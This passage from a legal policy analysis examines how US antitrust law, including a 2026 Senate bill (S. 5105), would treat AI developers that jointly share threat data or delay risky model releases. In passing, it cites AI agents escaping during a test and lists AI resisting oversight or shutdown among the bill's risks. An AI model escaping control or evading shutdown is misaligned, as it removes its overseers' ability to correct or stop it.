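The burden of proof explains only part of this delay. Courts usually place the burden on whoever claims an exemption, even when the statute doesn't assign it, as the Supreme Court did in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), an age-discrimination case. The kind of fact the developer must prove matters more. It can prove that it filed a document by producing a copy, but it can prove its state of mind only through testimony and years of internal records.

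Still, the defence has some value before anyone proves it. Some class action lawyers will choose another case rather than risk spending several years on this one and then losing to a jury that believes the developers.

### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Congress has used this form of protection before, in the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. Section 708 lets companies cooperate under voluntary agreements that the President approves. It originally exempted conduct that the President had requested under such an agreement, but in 1975 Congress replaced the exemption with a defence that companies have to prove.

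The President, rather than the competitors, must initiate an agreement under section 708. The Attorney General, after consulting the chairman of the FTC, must then find in writing that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the purpose. A government official must also authorize and actively supervise the work. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let medical suppliers coordinate the distribution of protective equipment during the pandemic.

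The defence applies in civil and criminal cases and extends to state laws similar to the federal antitrust laws. A company must prove that it followed the required procedure and that its conduct fell within the approved agreement. It does not have to prove its motives, but a plaintiff can defeat the defence by showing that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. A company that kept to the approved text can therefore judge fairly well, when it acts, whether a court will protect it.

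A President could try to use section 708 for AI today, and unlike most of the Act it has no expiry date. The law's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which would cover some of the dangers of advanced models. But the section's heading refers to "expansion of production capacity and supply", and agreement C, the joint 90-day delay, reduces supply. Developers would also need a President who wanted the agreement, and the current administration is probably not eager. According to the headline of Koenig's report, it sees the bid for a broad AI exemption as "moat-digging".

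### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The closer model for the AI bill is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The agencies' 2014 policy statement on sharing cyber threats had left companies worried about private plaintiffs and state law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by supporters of the AI bill who advised its sponsors, acknowledges that the 2015 Act may not have changed much about what antitrust law permits, but argues that it "dramatically improved clarity and certainty". Whether it did depends on how companies have used the Act.

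The Act's antitrust clause protects private entities that, for cybersecurity purposes, exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other deal with a cyber threat. A cyber threat indicator is technical information about an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. Another clause rules out price fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts, and exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning".

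The definition of "antitrust laws" fills the gaps that earlier immunities left. It includes section 5 of the FTC Act as far as that section covers unfair methods of competition, and state antitrust law only to the extent that it is consistent with the federal laws. If a state law that reaches further than federal law is not "consistent", the exemption does not apply to it, and a plaintiff would likely sue under that law.

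Under the Act's liability section, courts must "promptly" dismiss any lawsuit against a private entity for sharing or receiving threat indicators as the Act allows. A company that has shared a list of malicious addresses can therefore ask for early dismissal. The Act does not specify who must prove a cybersecurity purpose, but the facts are usually simple, since the list itself shows what the company shared.

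Congress set the Act to expire after ten years. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November in the law that ended a government shutdown, then extended it in short steps to September 30, 2026. A company that relies on the Act would need to check whether Congress has renewed it since. The Act still protects sharing that took place while it was in force, but it covers sharing during a gap only if Congress renews it retroactively.

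| | Section 708 | 2015 Act | S. 5105 (the 2026 AI bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the cooperation | The President | Any two private entities | Any two entities outside the federal government |
| Official step beforehand | Attorney General's written finding, and approval | None | Written notice, for delays only |
| Who proves purpose | The plaintiff, by showing intent to violate the antitrust laws | Not specified | The defendant |
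| State antitrust law | Included if similar to federal law | Included if consistent with federal law | Included if it does not conflict with federal law |
| Joint delay of a product | Possible, but an odd fit | Not protected | Protected |

### What the 2026 bill protects

The sponsors presented their bill mainly as a response to distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese labs had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Each developer sees only the accounts on its own service, so developers would counter distillation better by sharing information. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,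 testified that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, or S. 5105, reaches well beyond distillation. In the text that the sponsors released, it covers the potential for AI to do any of the following:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or a company that one of them controls, through theft, distillation or secret development that seriously threatens national security;
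- substantially help someone to build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a likely and significant effect on security or on public health or safety;
- make it substantially harder for its developers, its users or the authorities to oversee, control or shut it down;
- improve itself, or help other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above;
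- be open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

This list is probably wide enough for pacing agreements. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei's two reasons for slowing down were the July escape of OpenAI's agents and the growing use of AI to build better AI, and both fit the list. Many other safety problems fall outside it. For example, the bill would not help three developers who agreed to hold back a chatbot that encouraged suicidal users.

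The exemption protects two kinds of conduct. Under the sharing branch, companies may exchange information or assistance about a listed risk without telling anyone in advance. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. Agreement A, the exchange of threat reports and test results, fits this branch easily, as does the joint writing of tests under agreement B.

Under the delay branch, companies may agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI in order to reduce a listed risk. Limits on testing can serve safety because tests can themselves be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents escaped during one. An earlier version, filed by the senators on July 13 and included in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), protected the exchange of information "for the exclusive purpose of coordinating strategies" to delay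 AI. That arguably covered developers' talks but might not have covered the resulting agreement. The later bill removes this doubt by protecting companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements".

Before a joint delay begins, the companies must send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, stating the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill does not set a waiting period or require the Department to answer, so in an emergency three developers could stop a release on the afternoon they discover a danger. It also does not limit how long a delay may last or require a new notice if the companies extend one. The notice gives the companies much less certainty than a filing under the Shipping Act, because the Department can do nothing for two years and then argue in court that the exemption never applied.

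The timing of the notice is also unclear for a standing agreement. When the companies sign agreement C, they cannot describe the specific risk of a model that does not exist yet. Careful lawyers would file one notice at signing and another each time a model reaches the threshold.

The public cannot obtain these notices, and the government may use them only to seek an injunction under the bill. Customers and outside developers may therefore not know that a delay has begun, or what it covers. The limit on use might even hamper the companies. A developer that uses the delay branch as a defence in a private suit has to prove that it filed a notice, but under the bill, information in the notice "shall be used solely" for the injunction section. A judge would probably read this as a limit on the government, not on the company's own copy, though the text leaves room to argue otherwise.

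### What a developer would have to prove

Under the bill, the developer must prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk. If the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced, the developer loses. The delay branch does not mention good faith, but the clause on the burden of proof applies the good-faith requirement to both branches.

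The bill's "exclusive" purpose requirement allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes. Tax regulations for charities use similar language, and the courts' treatment of charities is discouraging for developers. In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court denied the Bureau a tax exemption for organizations with exclusively educational purposes. The Bureau taught the public about business fraud, but it also aimed to promote a profitable business community. A single substantial non-educational purpose was enough to rule out the exemption, however important the educational purposes were.

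Almost every safety agreement between developers has some commercial benefit, and a joint slowdown saves them money. The bill's main example, a joint effort against distillation, protects revenue as well as national security, because some Chinese companies release their distilled models for anyone to download, and those models compete with the American ones for customers. A plaintiff would argue that protecting revenue was a substantial purpose.

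The definition might protect the developers here, because the test is how much of the "action" was for other purposes. A court could divide the action into parts and examine each. A delay in which every restriction served safety would then pass, even if the executives were also glad to save money. If the court instead weighed the motives themselves, the delay might fail. The sponsors presumably did not intend to exclude every company that gains something from being safe, but the text is ambiguous.

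Agreement C is vulnerable on either reading. If a developer's safeguards are ready in the first week, the companies must explain the remaining 83 or so days separately. They might say that outside testers need the time, or that a fixed period is the only kind they can verify. Unless minutes from the time of signing record that reason, a jury may suspect that the companies chose 90 days because it was comfortable. Agreement B is easier to defend because each delay ends when the safeguards are in place.

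A company that receives information or assistance must also use it for a security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" against other uses. Otherwise it loses the whole exemption, including the protection for joint delays. A developer would probably limit test results to a safety team, record who had seen them and keep them away from the people who set prices or plan releases. This separation is hard to maintain because the researchers who understand a dangerous capability are often the ones building the next model. A startup with 20 employees may have no separate safety team.

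Just Security argues that the main benefit of the bill would come inside the companies, whose lawyers are currently too unsure of the law to let researchers contact their counterparts at other developers. The argument is persuasive for threat reports. A lawyer can read the bill, set up the controls and tell the researchers to go ahead, and few plaintiffs would have a reason to sue over a warning about hackers. It is less persuasive for a joint delay, because the lawyer would have to tell the board that the company's protection depends on whether a jury, several years later, believes its account of its own motives.

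### What the Attorney General can stop

The bill lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against companies that claim the exemption. The exemption does not protect them if they fail to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that their conduct is "reasonably likely to result in an overall increase" in the listed risks, whatever their purpose.

The second situation is unusual because it lets the government stop companies that have done nothing dishonest. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the announcement from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes the injunction as a remedy against those who "abuse" the exemption, but the bill's text is broader. Suppose three American developers delay their models for a year and a Chinese company uses the year to catch up. The Attorney General could argue that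 the delay had made theft, misuse or loss of control more likely overall. If that argument succeeded, the companies would have to release one another from their commitments. They would keep their defence against damages and owe nothing for having made the agreement, because the bill withdraws the exemption only in the Attorney General's injunction case.

This is a sensible way to treat an honest mistake, but the injunction may be difficult to obtain. The Attorney General can ask only for an order against "an action that violates the antitrust laws". The government would therefore apparently have to win an argument about catastrophic risk to remove the exemption, and then prove the violation under the per se rule or the rule of reason. A judge would be poorly placed to decide the argument about risk, which would involve comparing forecasts of what unreleased models might do.

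The bill also gives the Attorney General no power to stop a delay for being too long or too costly to customers, if developers prove their purpose and the delay does not increase the listed risks. State attorneys general and private parties cannot seek injunctions of their own against exempt conduct. Under the Shipping Act, the Maritime Commission can at least go to court over an unreasonable cut in service. Under the AI bill, a company that made its case honestly could keep a model off the market for much longer than necessary, as long as a jury would accept that safety was its purpose.

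### Where the text and the sponsors' account differ

The one-page summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization under "What Stays Illegal". A release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), claims that the bill "explicitly prohibits" such conduct. However, the clause in the bill naming these offences refers only to subsection (a)(1), which covers sharing. No similar clause applies to joint delays.

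Some of the difference is justified. Just Security describes a case that the sponsors' advisers want the bill to cover, in which several developers agree to release new models only to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese labs have less opportunity to distill them. An agreement to refuse most customers looks like a boycott, and an agreed limit on supply has much the same effect as fixing a price. If the list applied to the delay branch unchanged, it could remove that branch's protection.

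But the omission goes further than this reason requires. Courts usually presume that Congress acted deliberately when it put words in one part of a statute and left them out of another, as the Supreme Court did in *Russello v. United States* (1983). Developers that agreed on a minimum price for access to a dangerous model could argue that a high price limits its "use", which the delay branch allows, and that Congress banned price fixing only for sharing. A court that reads exemptions narrowly would probably reject this, and the developers would also have to prove that the price served only safety. Even so, the text would give them an argument that, according to the sponsors' summary, they should not have.

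The boycott problem is more serious because the delay branch protects agreements to limit the development or training "of artificial intelligence", not only of the companies' own AI. If the members of agreement B got cloud companies to cut off a developer that skipped the common tests, they would be limiting the training of AI, and they would say they did it to reduce a listed risk. The developer could challenge their motives but could not rely on the ban on boycotts.

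The sharing branch's list of forbidden exchanges covers prices and costs but omits customer lists and future competitive planning, both of which the 2015 Act excludes. The drafters may have left out competitive planning on purpose, because developers discussing a delay would need to mention their release dates. Release dates are also what a rival would most like to know. Under the bill, developers could exchange them without notifying anyone if the exchange concerned a listed risk and they could prove their purpose.

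The summary also overstates the notice requirement. The bill requires companies to notify the Justice Department only before a joint delay or limit, not before "any coordinated action". Companies that jointly blocked suspicious accounts would have to decide whether they were giving each other assistance or limiting the use of AI, and would have no defence if they guessed wrong.

Like the charity exemption, the defence either succeeds or fails completely, and no clause reduces the damages when it fails. The bill expressly preserves private suits for any violation it does not exempt. Suppose customers prove that a joint delay cost them $100 million. If the jury accepts that the developers acted for safety, the developers owe nothing. If it finds that saving money was also a substantial purpose, they owe $300 million plus the plaintiffs' legal fees, as they would for secretly fixing prices.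 The bill also keeps joint and several liability and adds no right of contribution.

Each company must also prove its own purpose. One developer might have careful records, while another has an email from its finance chief welcoming the savings. The bill does not make clear whether the second company's failure to prove its purpose also removes the first company's exemption. If it does not, the second company may have to pay damages for the entire agreement. A developer deciding whether to join would therefore have to consider its partners' records as well as its own.

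The bill's text is clearer than its model only on state law. The bill borrows the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust laws and adds that the laws in that definition "are consistent to the extent they do not conflict". *ARC America* found no conflict between federal antitrust law and state indirect-purchaser statutes, so the exemption would probably cover claims under those statutes, although Congress may have reasons to leave state enforcers more freedom. Borrowing the definition also makes the bill depend on a statute that may have lapsed. A drafter could avoid a dispute over this by copying out the definition in full.

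The bill would do little for the companies in the subscribers' suit of September 2026. Unlike the charitable annuities act, it has no clause that applies it to pending cases. Even if it did, the companies could not use the delay branch, because they exchanged approving posts about an essay without first notifying the Justice Department.

### Progress in Congress

Supporters tried to attach the exemption to larger legislation before they introduced it as a separate bill. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta offered a House version, titled *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The July 13 version from Schiff and Banks was an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed such a bill every year for decades, so members often try to add unrelated measures to it. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which left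 it available for a later vote without adopting it.

The separate bills followed on July 23. The House version, H.R. 9914, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), had nine sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee. FastDemocracy's bill tracker (2026) showed no further action by late August. Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Heritage Foundation's technology staff supported it, an unusually broad coalition for an antitrust exemption. Much of this support concerned Chinese theft, and the endorsements barely mention joint delays.

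After Amodei's essay in September, the delay branch attracted more attention. On September 17, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, though the wording suggests they had since lost it. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the version passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Negotiators who start from a committee's text have no duty to include an amendment that was awaiting a Senate floor vote.

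Little time remained after the November elections, and it was uncertain whether Congress would agree on a defence bill at all, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. Eastland reported then that they had cleared three measures on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment for the bill. The report did not mention the antitrust exemption, but it was about chips, so the omission is only weak evidence that negotiators had left the exemption out.

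Unless Congress passes the exemption in the final defence bill or separately, S. 5105 and H.R. 9914 will expire with this Congress on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors would have to introduce new bills. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Schiff will be in the majority and Banks and Latta in the minority. Two of the House sponsors, George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, are also among the three leaders of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to write and promote AI bills. But Lau and colleagues also report that the incoming majority has promised to investigate AI companies, including how they disclose safety incidents. Members who run those investigations may want mandatory incident reporting before they agree to protect developers from antitrust suits.

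## Guaranteeing rule-of-reason review

Congress can forbid courts to apply the per se rule to the protected conduct, instead of creating a defence like the one in the 2026 AI bill. This leaves liability in place and changes only the test for it. The plaintiff then has to prove harm to competition, and the defendants do not have to prove why they acted.

Congress guaranteed rule-of-reason review for joint research in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. At the time, many members worried that Japanese companies were sharing the cost of early research while American lawyers warned their clients against it. In 1993 Congress extended the Act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. In 2004 it added organizations that write technical standards. Congress did not think it was changing the law very much. Its 1993 findings, in the U.S. Code,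 suggest that companies had "mistakenly perceived" the antitrust laws as an obstacle to useful cooperation. Courts already took a similar view. In *Addamax v. Open Software Foundation* (1998), a maker of security software sued a joint venture of computer companies that had chosen a competitor's product. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit observed that genuine joint ventures rarely face the per se rule.

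### What the Act covers

The U.S. Code's *Rule of reason standard* (2024) protects anyone "making or performing a contract to carry out a joint venture". The U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993) seems to define a joint venture broadly. The definition includes activities by two or more parties aimed at systematic study, experiments, testing engineering techniques, making a product together, or exchanging research information. The parties do not need to form a company.

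Agreement A, the exchange of threat reports and test results, fits this definition, although the word "contract" poses some difficulty. Just Security argues that formal contracts often do not suit fast-moving work on AI risks. A researcher who warns a counterpart at another company during an attack is acting under a contract only if the two companies have already signed one. The three developers could solve this by signing a single standing agreement. They would also have to keep release dates out of most exchanges, because the Act excludes information about marketing or distribution that the venture does not reasonably need.

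The Act covers only part of agreement B. Writing and studying common tests is joint research, but each developer also promises not to release a model that scores above the threshold until safeguards are in place. The Act excludes any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving the marketing, distribution, or provision" of a member's products. The exceptions to this exclusion concern things the venture itself produces or invents, and each model belongs to its developer. Some of the Act's other exclusions do not apply to restrictions that are reasonably necessary for the venture, but this one has no such exception.

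The same words exclude agreement C, the joint 90-day delay. Two more exclusions would apply to a pacing agreement that limited training instead of release. The Act does not protect agreements that restrict members' "other research and development activities", unless the restriction is reasonably needed to stop someone from misusing the venture's confidential information. It also does not protect agreements that restrict what members produce outside the venture. Developers could argue that a shared limit on computing power is part of their joint safety research, and so does not restrict "other" research. This argument is weak because each company trains its own model with its own money.

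These exclusions made sense in 1984, because Congress wanted companies to do more research together without giving up the research they did separately. For safety agreements, the Act guarantees rule-of-reason review where a court would probably have applied it anyway, but not where the per se rule is a real danger. Holland & Knight describes the protection as only partial. Exclusion does not make an agreement unlawful, and its members can still argue that ordinary law calls for the rule of reason.

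The 2004 amendment offers another way to protect the common tests. A standards organization gets rule-of-reason review when it writes a voluntary standard or checks products against one, if its procedures are open, balance the interests involved, allow appeals and aim at consensus. This would help with Gomez's objection, since Cohere could take part. But the amendment's definition of a standards organization excludes the participating companies, and a note in the U.S. Code preserves the existing standard of review for their conduct. If three developers helped write a standard and then promised one another not to release any model that failed it, customers could still ask a court to hold the promise illegal per se.

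The Act also has a notice procedure, but members get rule-of-reason review whether or not they use it. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a member may send the Justice Department and the FTC the names of the parties and a description of the venture. One of the agencies then publishes a short notice in the Federal Register. Filing limits the damages that members can owe. A developer that misses the deadline loses that limit but keeps rule-of-reason review, whereas under S. 5105 a joint delay without notice has no protection.

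### A suit over agreement B

Suppose Congress passed a statute that guaranteed rule-of-reason review for all of agreement B, including the promise about releases. A developer's new model scores above the threshold, and the developer takes two months to add safeguards. Business customers who were waiting for the model sue all three companies.

The customers must first prove substantial harm to competition. They can do this with direct evidence, such as higher prices or lower output, or by showing that the defendants had market power and that the agreement was likely to harm competition. Market definition can decide the case. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), several states challenged contracts that stopped shops from steering customers towards cheaper credit cards. The states had shown that the shops' fees rose, but the Supreme Court held that a card network serves shops and cardholders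 in a single market, so evidence about one side was not enough. The states therefore lost before American Express had to justify its contracts.

The developers would try something similar by arguing that older models and foreign models are good substitutes for the delayed one. The 1984 Act would help them here, because it requires courts to consider "worldwide capacity" where appropriate, and Chinese developers have a lot of it. The customers would still have an easier task than the states did, because the Court noted in *American Express* that it had not needed a precise market definition to condemn some agreements between competitors, whereas the card contracts were agreements between a company and its customers. The customers would probably have more trouble proving causation. If the developer's own safety policy would have held the model back for seven weeks anyway, the agreement added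 only one week of delay.

If the customers prove harm, the developers must show that the agreement benefits competition. They could argue that common tests let buyers compare models they could not test themselves. Rutgers law professor Michael Carrier describes a similar argument in *The Rule of Reason* (2009). In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit accepted that a dental association's advertising rules could help patients compare dentists and protect them from misleading claims.

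The customers can then show that the developers could reasonably have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs American college sport, lost *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) at this step. It had limited the education-related benefits that colleges could offer athletes, and argued that fans preferred to watch amateurs. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*, the Supreme Court agreed that substantially less restrictive rules would have served any such preference. Customers suing over agreement B would propose that the developers run the tests, publish the scores and let each buyer decide whether to wait for safeguards, which would give buyers all the information without any delay.

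If the customers fail to show a good alternative, what happens next depends on where they sued, because federal appeals courts disagree about whether the analysis ends there (Carrier and Lemley, 2025, *Rule or Reason?*). In some circuits it does, and the defendants win. This follows the three steps the Supreme Court listed in *American Express* and *Alston*. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023) that the judge must go on to balance the harms against the benefits. The court expected this balancing to usually confirm the result, but it gives plaintiffs one more argument. The subscribers who sued in September 2026 chose a court in that circuit.

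The developers would find it difficult to answer the proposal to publish scores. They could reply that a buyer's informed choice does not protect other people, since a customer may willingly accept a model that could help a stranger make a pathogen. But they would then be defending the agreement as good for the public, and the rule of reason does not allow that defence.

### Public safety as a defence

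The leading case on this point is the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society barred its roughly 69,000 members from quoting a price until a client had chosen an engineer by reputation, and required them to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing prices. It argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The trial judge rejected this argument without deciding whether the danger was real, and the Supreme Court took the case to decide whether that was a mistake.

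The Court rejected the Society's argument because Congress has already decided that competition is good for the country, and called it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It made no exception for engineers even though their work affects public safety. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. He worried that the reasoning would threaten useful professional rules, such as minimum standards of competence, that also keep some competitors out.

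Agreement B is a minimum standard of this kind, so Blackmun's worry applies to it. Under the majority's reasoning, even proof beyond doubt that a delay had prevented a terrorist attack would not help three developers unless they could connect that benefit to competition. The Court took the same position in 2021, when it unanimously rejected the NCAA's appeal to the social value of amateur sport. It described the NCAA as seeking "special dispensation from the Sherman Act", as quoted in Constantine Cannon's *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's "Procompetitive Rationale" in Unanimous Ruling*.

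The 1984 Act does not change this. It requires courts to consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", which do not include danger to people who are not customers. A new statute that copied the clause unchanged would exempt developers from the per se rule but leave them without their main defence.

The engineers' case also shows drafters that rule-of-reason review does not always include a study of the market. The Court applied the rule of reason and still condemned the Society's ban on its face. It did much the same in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), where the NCAA had limited the number of football games that colleges could sell to television. The Court declined to use the per se rule because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams, but it held that a plain limit on price or output needs a justification even if nobody has proved market power. Courts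 and agencies have read that decision as approving a "quick look", which, Meese (2024) explains, lets plaintiffs skip the proof of harm in some cases.

Agreement C, a joint limit on supply, would be a likely candidate for a quick look. If a statute said only that "the rule of reason shall apply", plaintiffs could argue that a quick look was enough. The 1984 Act gives better protection because it requires courts to consider effects in "properly defined, relevant" markets. A drafter who wants plaintiffs to prove harm should keep those words or, better, expressly forbid abbreviated review.

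### Safety as product quality

Developers can try to avoid the engineers' case by arguing that a safer model is a better product, since antitrust law has always counted quality as a benefit. Carrier also accepts quality as a benefit. According to a summary from Rutgers, the brief that Carrier and 64 other professors filed in *Alston* objected that the NCAA was relying on values it had chosen itself instead of "price, quality or output".

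The best precedent is *County of Tuolumne v. Sonora Community Hospital* (2001), which Carrier also describes. The only hospital in its market required doctors to have certain training before they could perform caesarean sections, which kept family doctors from performing them. The Ninth Circuit found that this harmed competition but accepted patients' health as a benefit. The alternatives suggested by the family doctors' side would have cost the hospital considerably more. The court then weighed the harm against the benefit and ruled for the hospital. Like agreement B, the hospital's rule set a minimum safety standard that some suppliers did not meet.

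The argument works less well for AI because the people at risk are often not the buyers. A patient benefits personally from a well-trained surgeon, and customers will likewise value a test that catches a model's tendency to delete their files or leak their data. But a drug company that subscribes to a model gains very little, as a customer, from safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to make a weapon. Courts have generally refused to count benefits outside the market where the harm occurs. Brunell (2018) calls this a prohibition on "out-of-market" benefits and treats its future as one of the issues raised by *American Express*. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether such benefits count because the athletes had not raised the issue.

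Developers could try to connect the wider danger to the market by arguing that a disaster would frighten customers away from AI altogether, or lead to regulation that took many models off sale. This is close to Lawrence's point that preventing a catastrophe raises output. The argument is reasonable, but a court would want evidence. The NCAA also claimed that its rules increased demand, and the trial judge found little to support this. Developers would do better to cite contracts in which business customers require safety testing, or insurers' statements that they will not cover untested models.

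The engineers' case raises an objection even to agreements on safety that customers value. In a passage quoted in a Competition Policy International article, the Court listed safety with quality, service and durability among the things that improve when buyers can choose between offers. On this view, an agreement is unnecessary because customers who want a safe model can buy from the developer that takes the most care. The developers would have to explain why customers cannot tell which developer takes the most care.

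The quality argument is therefore fairly strong for the tests in agreement B that concern risks to customers themselves, and weak for tests that concern weapons. It hardly helps agreement C, because once the safeguards are ready, customers who wait out the rest of the 90 days receive the same model they could have had earlier.

### Making safety count

Congress could settle this by requiring courts to treat a reduction in specified risks as a benefit, whether or not it goes to customers. The list of risks in S. 5105 would be a starting point. The statute would also need to change the next step of the review, so that a less restrictive alternative defeats the agreement only if it would reduce the risks about as much. Otherwise, plaintiffs could still win by proposing a less effective alternative, such as having the developers publish their test scores.

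Judges in some circuits would then have the difficult task of balancing lost competition against safety. Suppose a joint delay costs customers $100 million and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the chance was one in 1,000, the delay is worth $500 million and the developers should win, but if it was one in 10,000, the delay is worth $50 million and they should lose. Experts on AI risk can easily disagree by a factor of ten, and a jury has no good way to choose between them.

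Congress could reduce this difficulty by requiring courts to rule for the developers if they prove a real reduction in risk and the plaintiff cannot suggest a comparable alternative. The developers would need to show that the agreement made people safer, but not by exactly how much. This would be close to the defence in S. 5105, except that the developers would have to prove what the delay achieved, not what their executives intended. Engineers could testify about safeguards and test results, and an email about saving money would matter much less.

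### How rule-of-reason cases end

A guarantee of rule-of-reason review may help defendants more than the engineers' case suggests, because most plaintiffs lose before the defendants have to justify their conduct. Carrier has counted the outcomes of rule-of-reason cases since 1977. *The Real Rule of Reason* (Carrier 1999) covers the period to early 1999, and the 2009 article covers the next ten years. He later extended the count to February 2021 for the *Alston* litigation, and Carrier and Lemley report the totals.

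| Period | Final rulings | Plaintiff failed to prove harm to competition | Judge balanced harms and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1999 | 495 | 84% | 20 cases |
| 1999–2009 | 222 | 215 cases (97%) | 5 cases |
| 2009–2021 | 180 | Nearly all, judging by the totals | 1 case |
| All | 897 | 809 cases (90%) | 26 cases |

Plaintiffs won only one of the 222 cases in the middle period. Critics such as Hanley, in *In Praise of Rules-Based Antitrust*, conclude that the rule of reason makes most conduct legal in practice. If they are right, a guarantee of rule-of-reason review is almost an immunity, without the filing duties or regulator that came with the Shipping Act.

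The counts overstate the developers' safety, though. Carrier included only final rulings, and nearly all of those were dismissals or summary judgments, which defendants usually request and usually win. He left out cases in which a judge refused such a request, many of which end in a settlement, and he could not count unreported jury verdicts. The figures are therefore good evidence that weak cases fail early, but they don't show how often a strong case leads to a payment.

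The sample also includes many kinds of dispute, such as those between manufacturers and their dealers. In 98 of the 215 cases that failed for lack of harm in the middle period, the court found that the defendants had no market power. Three of the few companies that can train the most capable models would have trouble arguing that they have none. The one plaintiff that won was the US government, in *United States v. Visa* (2003). Visa and MasterCard, which together dominated the market, each barred their member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. The court found that this reduced the number of cards and their features, and that the companies' justification was inadequate. A safety agreement among the leading developers looks more like that case than like a dispute between a manufacturer and a dealer.

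The counts also end just before the Supreme Court ruled for the athletes in *Alston*. A single case is weak evidence, but this one involved another agreement between competitors who together controlled their market.

### What changes for each kind of plaintiff

A guarantee makes the most difference to criminal prosecution. The 1984 Act applies "in any action under the antitrust laws", and the Justice Department prosecutes only per se offences, so executives who sign a safety agreement covered by a guarantee would have little reason to fear prison. In *United States v. Brewbaker* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed an executive's antitrust conviction for rigging bids with his company's distributor because the indictment did not describe a per se offence.

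The Justice Department and the FTC could still bring civil suits to stop the agreement. The 1984 Act's definition of antitrust laws includes section 5 of the FTC Act, so the FTC could not avoid rule-of-reason review by suing under its own statute. The agencies can demand documents before they sue and can afford economists, so they have a better chance than most plaintiffs of proving harm. But the FTC lost the dental case partly because it had never measured any increase in price or reduction in output.

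Under the guarantee, state attorneys general would keep their federal claims and their claims under similar state laws, but state courts could not apply their own per se rules. California could still allow claims by indirect purchasers, but those purchasers would have to prove harm to competition as well as their own losses.

Private plaintiffs could still win an injunction and, unless the statute also limited damages, three times their losses. The main effect on them is that suing would be more expensive, because a class action lawyer would have to pay economists to define a market and prove harm in it, with a high risk of losing. Fewer lawyers would take these cases, even for customers with good claims, and those who did would probably settle for less.

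### How much certainty a guarantee gives

A federal guarantee can bind every public or private antitrust plaintiff in American courts if it covers section 5 and state law, as the 1984 Act does, but it does not stop any of them from suing.

If the statute clearly covers an agreement, a developer can know when it signs which test a court will use. That may be enough for agreement A, because few plaintiffs could prove that an exchange of threat reports harmed competition. For agreement C, the developer's lawyers would still have to predict how a judge will define the market, whether customers can prove that the delay hurt them, and whether the court will consider safety at all. Only the question about safety can be settled in advance by the statute.

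A suit can end on a motion to dismiss if the complaint does not describe a plausible market or harm to competition. Carrier counted such dismissals together with summary judgments, which usually come after discovery, so his figures do not show how many defendants won before discovery. Customers of the leading developers could probably write a complaint that survives, because only a few companies make the most capable models. The athletes in *Alston* sued in 2014 and went through discovery and a trial before they won in the Supreme Court in 2021. Developers with a good defence of agreement B might win sooner, but they would probably have to hand over their internal messages first.

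## Cutting damages to the actual loss, or to nothing

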